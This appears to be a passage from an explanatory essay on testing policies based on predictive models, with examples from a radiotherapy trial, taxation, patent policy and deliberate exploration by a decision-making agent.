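The most direct remedy is to test the policy rather than the forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomized trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, average survival would be 50 per cent without the model and 40 per cent with it, however good its AUC was. Comparing survival before and after the model's introduction is less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time and survival may have been rising or falling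 anyway.

Such a trial can do irreversible harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in six-month survival from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers need nearly 400 patients in each arm, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. About half of the patients in the model's arm would have fast-growing tumors and lose their radiotherapy. If all the patients in that arm stayed in the trial to the end, about 40 would die within six months who would otherwise have lived longer. Running the trial is still far better than introducing the policy everywhere and never discovering the harm. But these deaths are a reason to look first for evidence that puts fewer patients at risk, and to stop the trial early if the harm becomes clear.

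The people in a trial may also respond differently than they would to a permanent policy. Suppose the ruler tests the high tax for one year and announces it after the peasant has planted. She collects 4, the most she has ever had, and concludes that the econometrician was right. But the peasant will stop planting only when he expects the tax to stay high. A longer trial would reveal this, but if he knows when the trial will end, he may wait for it to end.

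Finally, the response can depend on how many people or places the policy covers. Fudenberg and Levine imagine an international agency that sets patent policy for two countries competing for a foreign investor. If both countries grant the investor a monopoly, it invests in both, and the total benefit in each country is 3, counting the investor's profits. If both refuse, it still invests in both, and competition raises the benefit in each to 4. But if only one refuses, the investor moves everything to the other, and the benefit in the country that refused falls to 0. Testing a refusal in one country would therefore make the policy look harmful, even though both countries would gain if both refused.

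Researchers have to randomize units large enough to contain the response. A traffic service, for example, could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to make its announcement to all drivers. For a national inflation policy, the only unit is the country itself, and comparisons with other countries raise the agency's problem again.

### Deliberate exploration

An agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision can test its options. The shop owner could charge $3 in a few randomly chosen weeks. Rajeev Agrawal (1991) studied a controller that normally acts on its current estimate but is occasionally forced to choose at random. He estimated the unknown parameter from those forced choices and showed that the probability of error then falls at least exponentially, which allowed him to choose how often to force them. If the system itself sometimes changes, the agent has a reason never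 to stop exploring.

Exploration suits decisions that are frequent, low-stakes and reversible. A bank cannot safely frighten some of its depositors to find out whether they would panic, because a single bad result may end the bank. The agent that refuses to cross the troll's bridge never learns that the bridge would have held, but it would be right not to experiment if it had good evidence that crossing could cause a fatal explosion. Exploration can also mislead the shop owner, because customers who see an unannounced price of $3 may buy extra crates to store. Sales that week would then exceed weekly sales at a permanent price of $3.

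### Models of the response

Sometimes an agent can work out the response without testing it. If the patent agency knows the investor's payoffs, it can calculate that the investor would still do better by investing under competition than by not investing, and so avoid its mistake. Lucas similarly proposed that economists look for features that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and derive behavior from them. Fudenberg and Levine add that such a theory deserves confidence only if strong evidence from many times and places shows that those features are constant.

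Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer medical models that predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment over models that predict the outcome alone. Building such a model requires either large, high-quality randomized trials or observational records in which no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The medical center in their example could not have built one from its own records, because it had given everyone radiotherapy and had no untreated patients for comparison. It would have needed outside evidence, such as the finding that fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy.
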